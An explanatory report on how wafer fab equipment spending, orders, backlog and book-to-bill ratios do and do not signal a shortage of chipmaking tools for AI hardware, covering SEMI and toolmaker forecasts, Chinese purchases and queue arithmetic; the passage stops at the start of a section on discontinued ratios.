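# Wafer fab equipment spending, orders and backlog as signs of a shortage of chipmaking tools

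## What it means for chipmaking tools to be in short supply

A computer chip starts as a small patch on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Chip factories, or fabs, turn wafers into chips with large machines that the industry calls tools. A few dozen companies, the toolmakers, build these machines and sell them to chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The tools that work on the wafer itself, as opposed to those that test or package chips afterwards, are called wafer fab equipment, or WFE. The term also refers to yearly spending on these tools, which reached a record $116.9 billion in 2025 according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association.

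A fab's tools limit how many chips it can make. If toolmakers fall behind, the supply of processors and memory for AI falls behind too, months or years later, so people who forecast AI computing watch the toolmakers' order books. But nobody publishes a direct measure of tool scarcity. Spending, orders, backlog and delivery times can all rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a shortage. To interpret these figures, one has to know when in a tool's life each is recorded.

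### The tools and the companies behind them

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and the fab builds each layer with much the same cycle of steps, which ASML's *Strategic report* lists in order. A deposition tool first lays a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with light-sensitive photoresist. A lithography tool projects the circuit pattern onto the resist, and baking and developing fix it there. An etch tool then removes the excess material with reactive gases. An ion implanter may bombard the wafer to tune its electrical properties, and a last step strips off the resist. Cleaning tools wash the wafer along the way, while metrology and inspection tools measure the printed features and detect defects. Turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and can take up to six months.

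ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest patterns. Lam Research ranks first in etch and second in deposition, according to Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp*. Applied Materials sells the widest range of tools, covering deposition, etch, polishing, heat treatment and electron-beam inspection. Tokyo Electron sells resist coaters as well as deposition, etch and cleaning tools, and KLA specialises in inspection and metrology. Together these five companies hold around 70% of the global equipment market, according to a figure cited by the research firm TrendForce. ASML was the largest in 2025, with $27.5 billion of a market that TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts at $136.2 billion, including test equipment.

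The big buyers are also few: TSMC, which makes processors under contract for other companies; Intel; Samsung, which makes both memory and processors; and the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron. One company's decision to build a fab can therefore swing a toolmaker's orders for a quarter. A fab also needs every kind of tool, so a shortage of one kind can limit its output even when the others are plentiful. For example, a production line with all its etch tools but too few lithography tools can make only as many wafers as the lithography tools can process.

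### From forecast to first saleable wafer

The most detailed public account of how a chipmaker buys a tool, *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003), is more than twenty years old. It tracks the orders that one major chipmaker placed with one of the largest toolmakers around 2000. The process starts with the chipmaker's sales forecasts, which extend two to five years ahead. Planners use these to estimate the capacity each fab will need, and they request new tools where the existing ones fall short.

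The chipmaker then enters a nonbinding "soft order" in an online system that it shares with the toolmaker, giving the tool's specification and a requested delivery date. In this case the chipmaker forecast its purchases for the next seven quarters and revised the forecast every quarter. Of 143 soft orders, 43 never became purchases, and the delivery date changed for 76 of the other 100. In August 2026, on Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company's chief executive told investors that its largest customers now provide rolling eight-quarter forecasts along with longer-term commitments. The chipmaker in this case was already sharing forecasts only one quarter shorter around 2000, so the commitments are probably the new part.

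A toolmaker may schedule production of a tool and order the subsystems from its suppliers before it has a firm order. Starting too early risks leaving it with an expensive custom machine that nobody buys, but waiting makes the delivery late. A chipmaker can also pay for a better place in the queue. *Optimizing Capital Investment Decisions at Intel Corporation* describes a programme under which Intel bought options from its toolmakers, each giving it the right to faster delivery of some equipment.

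The chipmaker then places a firm purchase order. In the orders that Cohen and colleagues studied, assembly typically took three to five months, but the time varied widely, partly because some parts arrived late. The toolmaker ships the tool to the fab, where engineers install and qualify it, which means putting it through a long series of trials that it must pass before it can process wafers for sale. The whole cycle lasted about a year, and longer for some lithography tools. The first wafers then took up to six months to pass through the fab, so a tool that entered the forecast in January yielded its first finished chips around the middle of the following year.

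Public figures cover only the middle of this path.

| Stage | What happens | Where it enters the public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The chipmaker shares what it expects to need | Nowhere, apart from remarks on earnings calls |
| Reserved slot | The toolmaker schedules the tool | Not in orders; a deposit, if the chipmaker pays one, enters the toolmaker's balance sheet |
| Firm order | The chipmaker commits in writing | Bookings (new orders accepted in the period); backlog (orders accepted but not yet delivered) goes up; the lead time starts |
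| Assembly | The toolmaker builds and tests the tool | The toolmaker's inventory; its suppliers' sales |
| Shipment | The tool travels to the fab and the toolmaker invoices it | Billings, the basis of most spending totals; the lead time ends on delivery |
| Recognition of the sale | The toolmaker books the revenue, at shipment or after the customer's acceptance | Revenue; in many companies' accounts, backlog goes down only now |
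| Installation and qualification | Engineers connect the tool and prove that it works | Nowhere |
| First saleable wafers | Production begins | Later, the chipmaker's output and sales |

Publishers define orders and backlog slightly differently. ASML (2026) counts a booking once it has accepted a written authorization and keeps the order in its backlog until it records the sale, so a tool already in a customer's fab can still count as backlog. The U.S. Census Bureau's monthly survey of American factories, *Manufacturers’ Shipments, Inventories, & Orders*, counts only orders supported by binding legal documents, though letters of intent qualify.

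Because orders are counted once they are firm, earlier ordering can look like higher demand. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools*, reported in July that the two Korean companies were considering ordering earlier as delivery times lengthened. If a chipmaker signs six months sooner for the same tools, the toolmaker's bookings and backlog rise, even though the chipmaker buys no more tools than it otherwise would have.

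### Tightness, and what else holds back output

Tool tightness means that chipmakers want, and could install, more tools at current prices than toolmakers can deliver on the dates wanted. The definition refers to current prices because a toolmaker could always shorten its queue by charging more, and Applied Materials did report higher prices in 2026 on both new and existing products. It refers to dates because a chipmaker that orders in 2026 for delivery in 2028 adds to the backlog for two years even if no one is short of tools. It also excludes tools that chipmakers want but could not install on delivery.

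Chip output can also stall because chipmakers do not want more tools, even during a boom. PC Gamer's *Intel's in no hurry to get 14A all tooled up* reports that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said the company was buying tools aggressively for its current manufacturing processes but holding back on the coming one, 14A, until outside customers commit to it. If 14A chips later turn out to be scarce, toolmakers will not have been the cause. General weakness in demand is fairly easy to spot, since orders drop below shipments and the backlog shrinks, but hesitation by one group of buyers is much harder to see when another is ordering heavily, because industry totals combine the two.

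Cleanroom space is a separate limit from tools and has its own budget. A cleanroom is the dust-free hall where the tools stand, with its power, gas and water connections. Chipmakers build it first and install the tools later. For example, van Gerven (2026), in *Intel ups tool spending, confirms high-NA at 14A*, reported that Intel planned to spend much less on space that year and more on tools. A shortage of cleanrooms can distort the order figures in either direction. A chipmaker whose building runs late may ask the toolmaker to hold back tools it has already ordered, which keeps the backlog high even though the toolmaker could deliver. Or it may delay ordering, so that its demand is missing from the order figures until space becomes available, when the new orders can make tools scarcer. Applied Materials described something like the second case in August 2026, when customers who had found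 ways around their lack of space asked for more tools that same year.

A tool contains subsystems from many outside suppliers, and if one subsystem is late, the tool is late. The chipmaker sees the same delay whatever its cause, so by the definition above tools are tight, but the remedy depends on the cause. Applied Materials has nearly doubled its manufacturing space over several years and is hiring so that it can double its quarterly output of systems by 2028, but it cannot finish a machine that lacks a component, however much space and staff it has. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that toolmakers themselves faced waits that long for some critical parts. A part ordered then, at the longest of those waits, would arrive in January 2030. Predicting when a shortage of tools will end therefore requires knowing whether the bottleneck is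 in the toolmaker's plant or at its suppliers.

### Backlog and waiting time

Two pieces of arithmetic connect orders, shipments and delays. One is simple bookkeeping:

backlog at the end of a period = backlog at the start + orders − shipments − cancellations

Many publishers report orders net of cancellations, as the Census Bureau's survey does, and subtracting cancellations from those figures again would count them twice. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Manufacturers' Unfilled Orders (M3UFO) Survey* explains that the bureau uses the identity in reverse, deriving monthly new orders from shipments plus the change in unfilled orders. On the same page, the bureau recommends the ratio of unfilled orders to shipments as an indicator of pressure on manufacturing capacity.

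That ratio has a direct meaning: it is roughly how long an order waits. The reason is Little's law, a theorem about queues that John Little proved in 1961. It states that L = λW, where L is the average number of items in the queue, λ the average rate at which items arrive, and W the average time each one waits. Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, traces it to the plain fact that an item in a queue is also accumulating waiting time. Suppose N orders pass through a queue in a period of length T, and together they spend a total time A waiting. Then the average queue is A/T, the average wait is A/N, the arrival rate is N/T, and

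L = A/T = (N/T) × (A/N) = λW

The proof does not depend on the order in which a toolmaker serves its customers. If it serves its largest customers first, the average still holds, but it conceals short waits for some buyers and long waits for the rest.

When a backlog is steady, orders arrive as fast as tools ship, so dividing the backlog by the shipment rate gives the wait. When the backlog is growing, orders outpace shipments, and the shipment rate is the one to use for an order placed today because it determines how fast the queue ahead clears. Using the result as a forecast goes beyond the theorem. Little notes that the exact result leaves its user "in the measurement business, not the forecasting business", and the estimate is reliable only if shipments continue at the assumed pace and the toolmaker fills orders roughly in turn.

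If a toolmaker ships 100 tools a quarter and has a backlog of 300, a new order waits three quarters. If orders then rise to 120 a quarter while output stays at 100, the backlog grows by 20 each quarter. After four quarters it reaches 380, and the wait is 3.8 quarters. If the toolmaker then raises output to 130 a quarter, the wait falls to 380/130, or about 2.9 quarters. That is slightly shorter than at the start, although the backlog is 27% larger. A record backlog is therefore weak evidence of tight supply unless it is compared with the rate of shipments.

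Suppose next that 60 of those 380 orders are duplicates, because worried chipmakers have ordered the same tool from two suppliers and mean to cancel whichever comes later. The real backlog is then 320, and at 100 tools a quarter the real wait is 3.2 quarters instead of 3.8. If all the duplicates came in during the past year, genuine orders were 420 rather than 480, or 105 a quarter. Genuine demand has therefore grown by 5%, while the toolmaker's books show growth of 20%. Forecasts have the same problem. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2004) uses "forecast inflation" for the share of forecast orders that the buyer never places.

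The toolmaker that expanded to 130 tools a quarter because of those order books can now build 25 more a quarter than its customers want in the long run. In the quarter when the chipmakers cancel, genuine new orders are still 105, but net bookings fall from 120 to 105 − 60 = 45. An outsider would see orders drop by more than 60% when demand had not changed. Chipmakers can't duplicate their orders for EUV tools in this way, because ASML is the only supplier. A chipmaker can still ask ASML for more tools than it needs, or ask for them earlier than it needs them.

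ASML's 2025 accounts can be used to test both rules. The company began the year with a backlog of €35.9 billion and took in net bookings of €28.0 billion. Its backlog covers only systems, not servicing, so we subtract the €24.5 billion of net system sales in ASML's *Financial performance* rather than the better-known total of €32.7 billion. The identity gives a year-end backlog of €39.5 billion, while ASML reported €38.8 billion. Cancellations, repriced orders or exchange rates could explain the gap, which is under 2% of the backlog.

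ASML's backlog at the end of 2024 equalled about 20 months of that year's system sales, and its backlog at the end of 2025 equalled about 19 months of 2025 sales. The implied wait shortened a little, even though 2025 closed with record orders, because sales grew faster than the backlog. The choice of sales period makes a bigger difference. The end-2025 backlog would take 21 months to clear at the pace of ASML's third quarter, but 15 months at the pace of its fourth. None of these figures is strictly a lead time, since some of the orders probably have late delivery dates that the chipmakers chose themselves.

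## Spending totals and spending forecasts

The figure people quote most for the industry as a whole is yearly spending on tools, which usually comes from SEMI, an industry association. SEMI compiles one total from toolmakers' sales and another from a database of the factories that buy the tools, and the two totals differ for the same year. Several toolmakers also publish their own estimates.

### How SEMI compiles its figures

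SEMI's *Equipment Market Data Subscription (EMDS)* (2026) reports monthly billings, the value of tools invoiced, going back to 1991. It draws on more than 90% of the world's equipment suppliers and gives totals for seven regions and 22 categories of equipment about six weeks after each month ends. Toolmakers send their monthly sales to an outside financial firm. According to SEMI (2026), only that firm sees an individual company's numbers, and Japanese toolmakers report through their own national association. SEMI also collected orders this way from 1997 but stopped in 2016, so its current data cover sales but not orders.

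WFE, as SEMI defines it, is mostly wafer processing equipment, the tools that deposit, print, etch and inspect. It also includes equipment for making masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern in a lithography tool, and equipment that serves the fab as a whole. SEMI (2026) put 2025 WFE sales at $116.9 billion. Headlines usually quote the total that also includes testing, assembly and packaging machines, which was $135.1 billion. That total grew faster than sales of wafer processing tools, by 15% against 12%, because sales of test equipment rose 55%.

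Even SEMI's own totals for a finished year can differ slightly. It has given 2022 sales as both $107.4 billion and $107.6 billion, probably because its forecasts leave out the machines that make blank wafers (SEMI, 2023), while its billings include them under "other front-end" (SEMI, 2020).

SEMI forecasts sales every July and December by combining the year's sales so far with the toolmakers' own outlooks, and it uses its factory database to guide the WFE part of the forecast. Analysts build that database one fab at a time from company filings, spending plans, investor presentations and production schedules. The third-quarter edition of SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists 1,612 facilities and production lines, including 150 future ones with varying odds of starting production. It counts all the equipment a fab needs, whatever its origin. According to SEMI's *Fab Equipment Spending* (2013),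 the sales data track only new tools, while the database also includes used tools and tools that chipmakers build for themselves.

SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) covers the 424 of those fabs and lines that work on wafers 300 millimetres across, the largest size in commercial use and the standard for advanced processors and memory. SEMI uses its factory database to guide the sales forecast and checks the database against the sales data, so the forecast and the database are not independent measurements.

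### Why the totals for 2026 differ

At least four figures are available for wafer fab equipment (WFE) spending in 2026. Two come from toolmakers' October earnings calls, reported in EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026) and *KLA's 2027 Outlook Places the Wafer-Equipment Market Above $200 Billion* (2026).

| Estimate | Made in | 2026 total | Coverage |
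|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI, sales forecast | July 2026 | $143.9 billion | New WFE, all wafer sizes |
| SEMI, 300mm outlook | Third quarter, publicised in October | $149 billion | New, used and in-house equipment, 300mm fabs only |
| SEMI, World Fab Forecast | Third quarter | $159 billion | New, used and in-house equipment, all wafer sizes |
| Lam and KLA | October 2026 | Mid-$150 billions | Each company's own definition of the market |

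SEMI's figure for 300mm fabs exceeds its figure for all fabs partly because the two differ in coverage and partly because they assume different growth in 2026. The 2025 figures show the effect of coverage alone, because the year is over and differences between forecasts don't affect them. The growth rates in the database imply about $123 billion of equipment spending in 2025 across all wafer sizes, 5% more than the $116.9 billion of sales. If the same 5% applied in 2026, the July sales forecast would correspond to about $152 billion in the database. The remaining $7 billion arises because the later database edition assumes that spending grows 29%, while the July forecast assumed 23%.

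Timing also explains most of the gap between SEMI's July forecast and the toolmakers' figures. Billings for all equipment were $36.55 billion in the first quarter, according to TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*, and $40.53 billion in the second, according to SEMI (2026). On 3 December, SEMI (2026) announced that third-quarter billings were 45% higher than a year earlier. They were $48.84 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026), which brings the total for the three quarters to $125.9 billion. To match SEMI's July forecast of $165.9 billion for the full year, fourth-quarter billings would have to fall 18% from the third quarter, to $40.0 billion.

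Nobody seems to expect that drop. Lam forecasts revenue of $8.6 billion for the December quarter, up from $8.2 billion in the September quarter, and KLA forecasts $4.7 billion, up from $4.1 billion. If industry billings stay at their third-quarter level, they will total $174.8 billion for the year. WFE made up 87% of total sales in SEMI's July forecast, and the same share of $174.8 billion is about $152 billion. For WFE to reach $155 billion at that share, fourth-quarter billings would have to rise by about 8%. An estimate in the mid-$150 billions therefore looks close to right, and SEMI's forecast of $143.9 billion looks out of date. SEMI had not replaced it by 5 December 2026, but its next forecast is due that month.

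Estimates for completed years nearly agree. TechInsights' 2025 total of $136.2 billion is within 1% of SEMI's. A forecaster comparing two WFE estimates should first check when each was made, then what it covers, and should always take growth rates from a single series. For example, dividing Lam's October estimate for 2026 by SEMI's sales for 2025 gives growth of about 33%, but part of that may only reflect Lam and SEMI defining the market differently.

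### Why record spending does not reveal a shortage

A chipmaker cannot buy a tool that nobody can deliver, and a toolmaker cannot sell a tool that nobody wants. Let D be the value of the tools that chipmakers want in a given year at current prices and could install, and K the value of what toolmakers are able to deliver. Then

spending = min(D, K)

Tools are tight when D is greater than K. Total spending alone shows that D and K are each at least as large as that total, but not which is larger. Two imaginary years illustrate this, with amounts in billions of dollars.

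| | Year of shortage | Year of slack |
|---|---|---|
| Tools chipmakers want and could install (D) | 180 | 150 |
| Tools toolmakers can deliver (K) | 150 | 180 |
| Spending | 150 | 150 |
| Demand left waiting | 30 | 0 |
| Toolmakers' idle capacity | 0 | 30 |

Wafer fab equipment spending could reach the same record, say $150 billion, in a year of shortage or a year of slack. Chipmakers in the shortage would have spent a fifth more if the tools had been available, while toolmakers in the slack year would have idle staff and floor space and would probably regret their last expansion.

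Actual WFE sales are just as poor a sign of a tool shortage. They reached a new high every year from 2022 to 2025, and 2026 will be the fifth record year in a row. The run includes both 2023, when demand for chips was soft and memory makers cut their purchases sharply, and 2026, when toolmakers complain of missing parts.

Growth rates are a little more informative. Billings rose 21% between the second and third quarters of 2026. To achieve that, toolmakers must have had spare capacity in the second quarter, added some over the summer, raised prices, or invoiced a batch of expensive machines that had been close to completion. A sharp rise in spending is therefore evidence that supply can respond, though there may still be a shortage if demand rose more. If toolmakers couldn't increase output, spending would stay roughly flat however much more chipmakers wanted to buy. Flat spending alongside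 a growing backlog would therefore be a more worrying sign than another record in spending.

Industry totals also hide shortages of particular tools, and a severe shortage of one kind of tool can reduce total spending. Suppose chipmakers want $50 billion of lithography tools and $100 billion of everything else, while toolmakers can deliver $40 billion and $130 billion. Total capacity of $170 billion exceeds total demand of $150 billion, so the totals show no shortage. Yet chipmakers get only $40 billion of lithography tools and spend at most $140 billion overall. They may spend even less, because a fab waiting for lithography tools has little reason to take delivery of the etch tools that go with them.

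### Prices, product mix and Chinese buying

The total is in current dollars, so it rises when toolmakers charge more. SEMI forecast in July that WFE would grow 23.1% in 2026. If prices rose 5% that year, the amount of equipment would grow by only about 17%. Higher prices in a shortage also shorten the queue for tools, but they may increase total spending. A forecaster who saw only the total would mistake that increase for a worsening shortage. Toolmakers' reported profit margins can help separate price from volume. Exchange rates add some noise, since ASML reports in euros and Tokyo Electron in yen.

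Spending also rises when chipmakers switch to more expensive tools. Suppose that in one year toolmakers sell 100 machines at $10 million each, and the next year they sell 90 of those and 10 of a newer kind at $40 million each. Spending grows 30%, from $1 billion to $1.3 billion, although the number of machines is unchanged. SEMI attributes part of the 2026 record to this sort of change, saying that AI chips have more complex designs that need more equipment per unit of output.

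Comparing spending with the capacity added each year measures the effect better than the common comparison of growth in spending with growth in total capacity. Total capacity accumulates, so even constant spending would increase it every year. SEMI expects spending on 300mm fabs to rise 31% in 2026 and their installed capacity to rise only 7%, but this gap doesn't show that each dollar buys far less than it used to. If capacity is 100 units at the end of 2025, SEMI's growth rates add 7 units in 2026 and about 10 in 2029, an increase of 43%. Spending rises about 52% over the same period, so a unit of new capacity costs about 7% more in 2029 than in 2026 on SEMI's forecast. The estimate is rough, because some of the money upgrades existing lines, and tools bought late in one year start work in the next.

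Chinese buying has distorted the totals more than prices or product mix have. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. A chipmaker that fears losing access to a tool has good reason to buy it early, and to buy more than it can use at once. World sales of all equipment fell only 1.3% in 2023 (SEMI, 2024), while sales to China grew 29% to $36.6 billion (Shen, *Global semiconductor equipment billings slip in 2023, says SEMI*). Sales to China then reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024 (SEMI, 2025). All three years look different when China is subtracted from the world total. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and the Chinese figure for 2022 is calculated from the 29% growth rate.

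| Year | World | China | Rest of the world | Change, world | Change, rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 107.6 | 28.4 | 79.2 | | |
| 2023 | 106.3 | 36.6 | 69.7 | −1% | −12% |
| 2024 | 117.1 | 49.5 | 67.6 | +10% | −3% |
| 2025 | 135.1 | 49.3 | 85.8 | +15% | +27% |

Outside China, the industry had a two-year slump that the headline figures barely show, and the AI boom of 2025 was nearly twice as strong as in those figures. The rest-of-the-world column is usually a better guide to tools for leading-edge processors and high-bandwidth memory, although it also includes spending on many ordinary chip factories.

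It is hard to tell how much of the Chinese buying was stockpiling, because SEMI records tool sales but not whether the tools are in use. Stockpiling should eventually lead to a slump as buyers use what they have stored, and SEMI has repeatedly predicted a decline. In December 2023 it expected a mild contraction in China the following year, but sales rose 35%. In December 2024 SEMI (2024) expected a contraction in 2025, and sales fell by half a percent. A year later SEMI (2025) expected a gradual decline from 2026, but Chinese purchases in the first quarter of 2026 were 7% higher than a year earlier. Since no slump has come in three years, either most of the tools went into working factories, or each new round of export rules revived the fear that had started the buying. SEMI attributes the spending to real capacity, mainly for older kinds of chip.

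China's motive for buying tools makes little difference to other chipmakers in the short run, because a tool stored in a crate in Shanghai took up as much of the toolmaker's capacity as one that is running. In 2023 and 2024 Chinese orders filled production slots that buyers elsewhere had given up, which kept sales high through what would otherwise have been a slump. In 2026 the same orders compete with those of the memory makers and TSMC. If Chinese buying finally fell, some of that capacity would become available to other chipmakers, and world spending could stagnate even as the supply of tools for AI chips improved.

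### Revisions to the forecasts for 2026

Forecasters have raised their forecasts for 2026 several times. The table shows these forecasts in billions of dollars. SEMI's December 2025 figure for WFE is calculated from its growth rate.

| Forecast | All equipment, 2026 | WFE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI, December 2024 | 139 | 123 |
| SEMI, July 2025 | 138.1 | 122.1 |
| SEMI, December 2025 | 145 | 126 |
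| SEMI, July 2026 | 165.9 | 143.9 |
| Lam, first estimate in 2026 | | 135 |
| Lam, second estimate | | 140 |
| Lam, October 2026 | | Mid-150s |

The forecast hardly changed for a year. Then SEMI raised its figure by 14% in seven months, and Lam raised its own by about 15% during 2026. SEMI's forecast for 300mm equipment followed a similar pattern. *Global 300mm Fab Equipment Spending Forecast to Reach Record $119 Billion* (SEMI, 2023) projected spending of $118.8 billion in 2026. More than two years later, in October 2025, SEMI's forecast for 2026 was slightly lower, at $116 billion. By April SEMI (2026) had raised it to $133 billion, and by the autumn to $149 billion.

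Most of SEMI's July increase came from memory. Between December and July, its forecast of DRAM equipment sales in 2026 rose 50%, from about $26 billion to $38.8 billion. Its forecast for foundry and logic, the category that includes AI processors, rose 11%, and its forecast for NAND, the memory used for storage, fell. Part of the DRAM revision reflected higher sales in 2025 than SEMI had expected. In December 2025, with the year nearly over, it forecast DRAM equipment sales of $22.5 billion for the year, but the July growth rate implies that they came to about $27.9 billion. NAND equipment sales were $3.4 billion lower than forecast, which partly offset the DRAM error and helped keep the error in total WFE to 1%. The breakdown by type of chip is evidently much less reliable than the total, though it is what someone forecasting AI hardware most needs.

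Taken literally, these upward revisions mean that tools are getting less scarce. A forecast of sales is a forecast of deliveries, so a forecaster who raises it by $20 billion must believe that toolmakers can deliver $20 billion more than he or she previously thought. Demand must be at least that high too, but the revision doesn't show how far it exceeds deliveries. If toolmakers had already been at their limit in December 2025, extra demand would have lengthened the queue without raising the forecast for 2026.

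Upward revisions to spending forecasts can warn of a shortage because toolmakers and their suppliers decide how much to expand a year or more ahead, partly on the basis of those forecasts. A large, sudden increase in demand uses up the spare capacity they allowed for, and buyers then have to wait. This is plausible for 2026, but toolmakers turned out to have a lot of spare capacity. In the third quarter they sold equipment at an annual rate of $195 billion, 35% more than SEMI had forecast for 2026 a year earlier.

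The pattern of revisions across years gives a somewhat better clue. When supply is the limit, extra demand cannot raise this year's deliveries much, so it should appear mainly in the forecasts for later years. Between April and October 2026, SEMI raised its 300mm forecast by 12% for 2026, about 14% for 2027, about 25% for 2028 and 32% for 2029. A queue for tools would produce this pattern, but so would a forecaster's new belief in faster growth, because higher growth rates compound. Evidence from outside the forecasts, such as delivery times, would be needed to decide between the two.

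A forecaster's reasons can be more useful than the number. Lam warned alongside its October forecast that shortages of cleanroom space and some components could keep the industry from meeting demand. Its figure is therefore partly an estimate of supply, and demand is somewhere above it. Of the two shortages, only the lack of components makes tools tight in the sense used here.

### The slump that SEMI forecast for 2023

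SEMI's largest recent error was in forecasting a downturn. In July SEMI (2023) forecast that equipment sales would fall 18.6% that year, to $87.4 billion. Circuits Assembly's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Sales to Total $87B in 2023, SEMI Forecasts* reports that SEMI expected WFE to fall 18.8%, to $76.4 billion, a steeper decline than the 16.8% it had predicted at the end of 2022. Actual equipment sales were $106.3 billion, 22% above the July forecast, and WFE rose to a record of about $96 billion.

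SEMI's own data had given reason to doubt its July forecast. In June, SEMI (2023) had reported first-quarter billings of $26.8 billion, 9% more than a year earlier. To match the forecast, billings in the other three quarters would have had to average $20.2 billion, about 25% less than in the first. Second-quarter billings were $25.8 billion.

Most of the error came from China. Its purchases in the first quarter were $5.9 billion, 23% less than in the same quarter of 2022, but they averaged more than $10 billion a quarter over the rest of the year. If they had stayed at the first-quarter level, world sales would have been about $93 billion, so the Chinese increase accounts for roughly $13 billion of the $19 billion error. By December SEMI had cut its forecast decline in WFE to 3.7% and gave Chinese spending as the main reason. Forecasts based on the factory database were no more accurate than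 those based on the survey of toolmakers. In March SEMI's *Global Fab Equipment Spending on Track for 2024 Recovery After 2023 Slowdown* (2023) forecast a 22% fall in fab equipment spending, and in September SEMI (2023) still expected a 15% fall.

In recent years, SEMI's forecasts have missed more in one direction than the other, rather than being too low in slumps and too high in booms. These are its forecasts of WFE for the year in progress, in billions of dollars.

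| Year | July forecast | December forecast | Outcome | Outcome compared with July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 76.4 | 90.6 | 96 | +26% |
| 2024 | 98 | 101 | 104.3 | +6% |
| 2025 | 110.8 | 115.7 | 116.9 | +6% |

All six forecasts were too low, including those SEMI made with only weeks of the year left. SEMI also raised its forecast for 2019, when *Global Fab Equipment Spending Rebounds in Second Half of 2019* cut the predicted fall in spending for that year from 18% to 7% after memory makers resumed buying. If the July 2026 forecast is 6% too low, as in the previous two years, WFE for 2026 will be about $153 billion, which agrees with the estimate from quarterly billings.

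Three years is a small sample, however, and in all three there was demand that SEMI had not expected, first from Chinese buyers and then from AI. The next surprise could be weaker demand. Some of SEMI's longer-range forecasts for single segments have been too high. In December 2023 it expected NAND equipment sales of $16.2 billion in 2025, but they came to between $10 billion and $11 billion.

The events of 2023 also show that a forecast of lower spending is poor evidence that toolmakers will have spare capacity. In mid-2023, a reader of SEMI's forecast would have expected nearly a fifth of toolmakers' capacity to be free by the autumn, but Chinese chipmakers took up that capacity.

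### Forecasts for 2027

Lam and KLA both expect WFE to exceed $200 billion in 2027. Applied Materials expects growth of more than 30%, which would also lift a market in the mid-$150 billions above $200 billion. SEMI's figures are lower. Its July forecast was for WFE to grow 21.8%, to about $175 billion, and its newer World Fab Forecast puts equipment spending at $180 billion, 14% more than in 2026.

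At the 87% share used above, billings of $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026 include about $42 billion of WFE. To reach SEMI's $175 billion, toolmakers would have to average $44 billion a quarter, little more than their present rate. To reach $200 billion, they would have to average $50 billion a quarter, 18% above that rate. This is a demanding target for an industry short of components, but the increase is smaller than the one toolmakers achieved between the second and third quarters of 2026.

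New fab construction also points to higher spending, since SEMI has long treated it as an early sign of equipment purchases. Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026) reports that SEMI expects construction spending on 300mm fabs to rise 23% in 2026 and 33% in 2027, to $63.3 billion. The number of new fabs and lines starting up should rise from 13 to 23. Buildings that open in 2027 will ease the shortage of cleanrooms and could therefore make tools scarcer.

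Toolmakers know more about 2027 than outsiders do, because their largest customers share purchasing plans up to eight quarters ahead. But they also have reasons to forecast high spending. A high forecast supports the share price, encourages hesitant chipmakers to order before the queue grows, and helps persuade suppliers to invest in making more parts. The customers' plans may also contain order inflation. Toolmakers do have a reason for caution, since one that persuades its suppliers to expand for a boom that never comes may have to pay for parts it doesn't need. Investors punish a company that misses its own revenue guidance but rarely hold it to a forecast of the whole market fifteen months out, so the guidance for the next quarter deserves more trust than the $200 billion market forecast. Once the year is over, a toolmaker also has a mild incentive to estimate the market's size low, because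 its own share then looks larger.

SEMI has incentives to be both optimistic and cautious. Toolmakers are among its members and supply its data, and it promotes the industry to governments, which ought to make it optimistic. But it also sells its forecasts to companies that plan with them, and it probably loses fewer subscribers when a forecast turns out too low than when it predicts a boom that doesn't happen. Its record since 2023 suggests that caution has outweighed optimism.

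The matching forecasts from Lam, KLA and Applied Materials are weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the companies sell to the same few chipmakers and hear much the same plans. KLA also gave its figure a week after Lam had published an identical one. If TSMC or Samsung has overstated what it will need in 2027, all three forecasts are too high, and SEMI's next forecast, which draws on the toolmakers' outlooks, will include part of the error.

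## Book-to-bill ratios

Spending figures count only the tools that toolmakers have delivered, so measuring unfilled demand also requires data on orders. The book-to-bill ratio divides a period's bookings, or new orders, by its billings. For twenty years, a monthly ratio for North American toolmakers was one of the industry's standard signs of where demand was heading, until SEMI stopped publishing it at the start of 2017.

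### How SEMI calculated the ratio

SEMI calculated the ratio from the worldwide orders and billings of toolmakers headquartered in North America. It therefore included Applied Materials' sales in Korea but not ASML's sales in Arizona. The North American toolmakers made up roughly half the market. They billed about $7.2 billion in the last quarter of 2017, based on the monthly average in SEMI (2018), while SEMI (2017) put worldwide billings in the previous quarter at $14.3 billion. The published ratio also combined wafer fab equipment with packaging and test machines.

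For June 2016, SEMI (2016) reported orders and billings of $1.71 billion each, a ratio of 1.00, which means toolmakers took $100 of new orders for every $100 of equipment they invoiced. Both amounts were averages of the monthly totals for April, May and June. SEMI published only three-month averages, following a practice of the U.S. Department of Commerce, because single months are too volatile. An outside financial firm, David Powell, Inc., compiled the figures from the toolmakers' submissions without auditing them.

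Monthly changes in a three-month average are easy to misread. Consecutive averages share two months, so the change between them depends only on the month that enters and the month that leaves. Average orders fell by $37 million between May and June 2016, so orders in June were 3 × 37 = $111 million lower than in March. The drop may reflect a strong March more than a weak June. Comparing averages three months apart avoids the overlap.

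A falling ratio isn't always bad news, because it can result from higher billings. In October 2016 the ratio dropped from 1.05 to 0.91, its first reading below 1 in 11 months. According to SEMI (2016), billings had risen 9% while orders had fallen 5%, so more than half of the drop came from toolmakers shipping more. Billings and orders were both well above their levels of a year earlier.

### Why the published ratios ended

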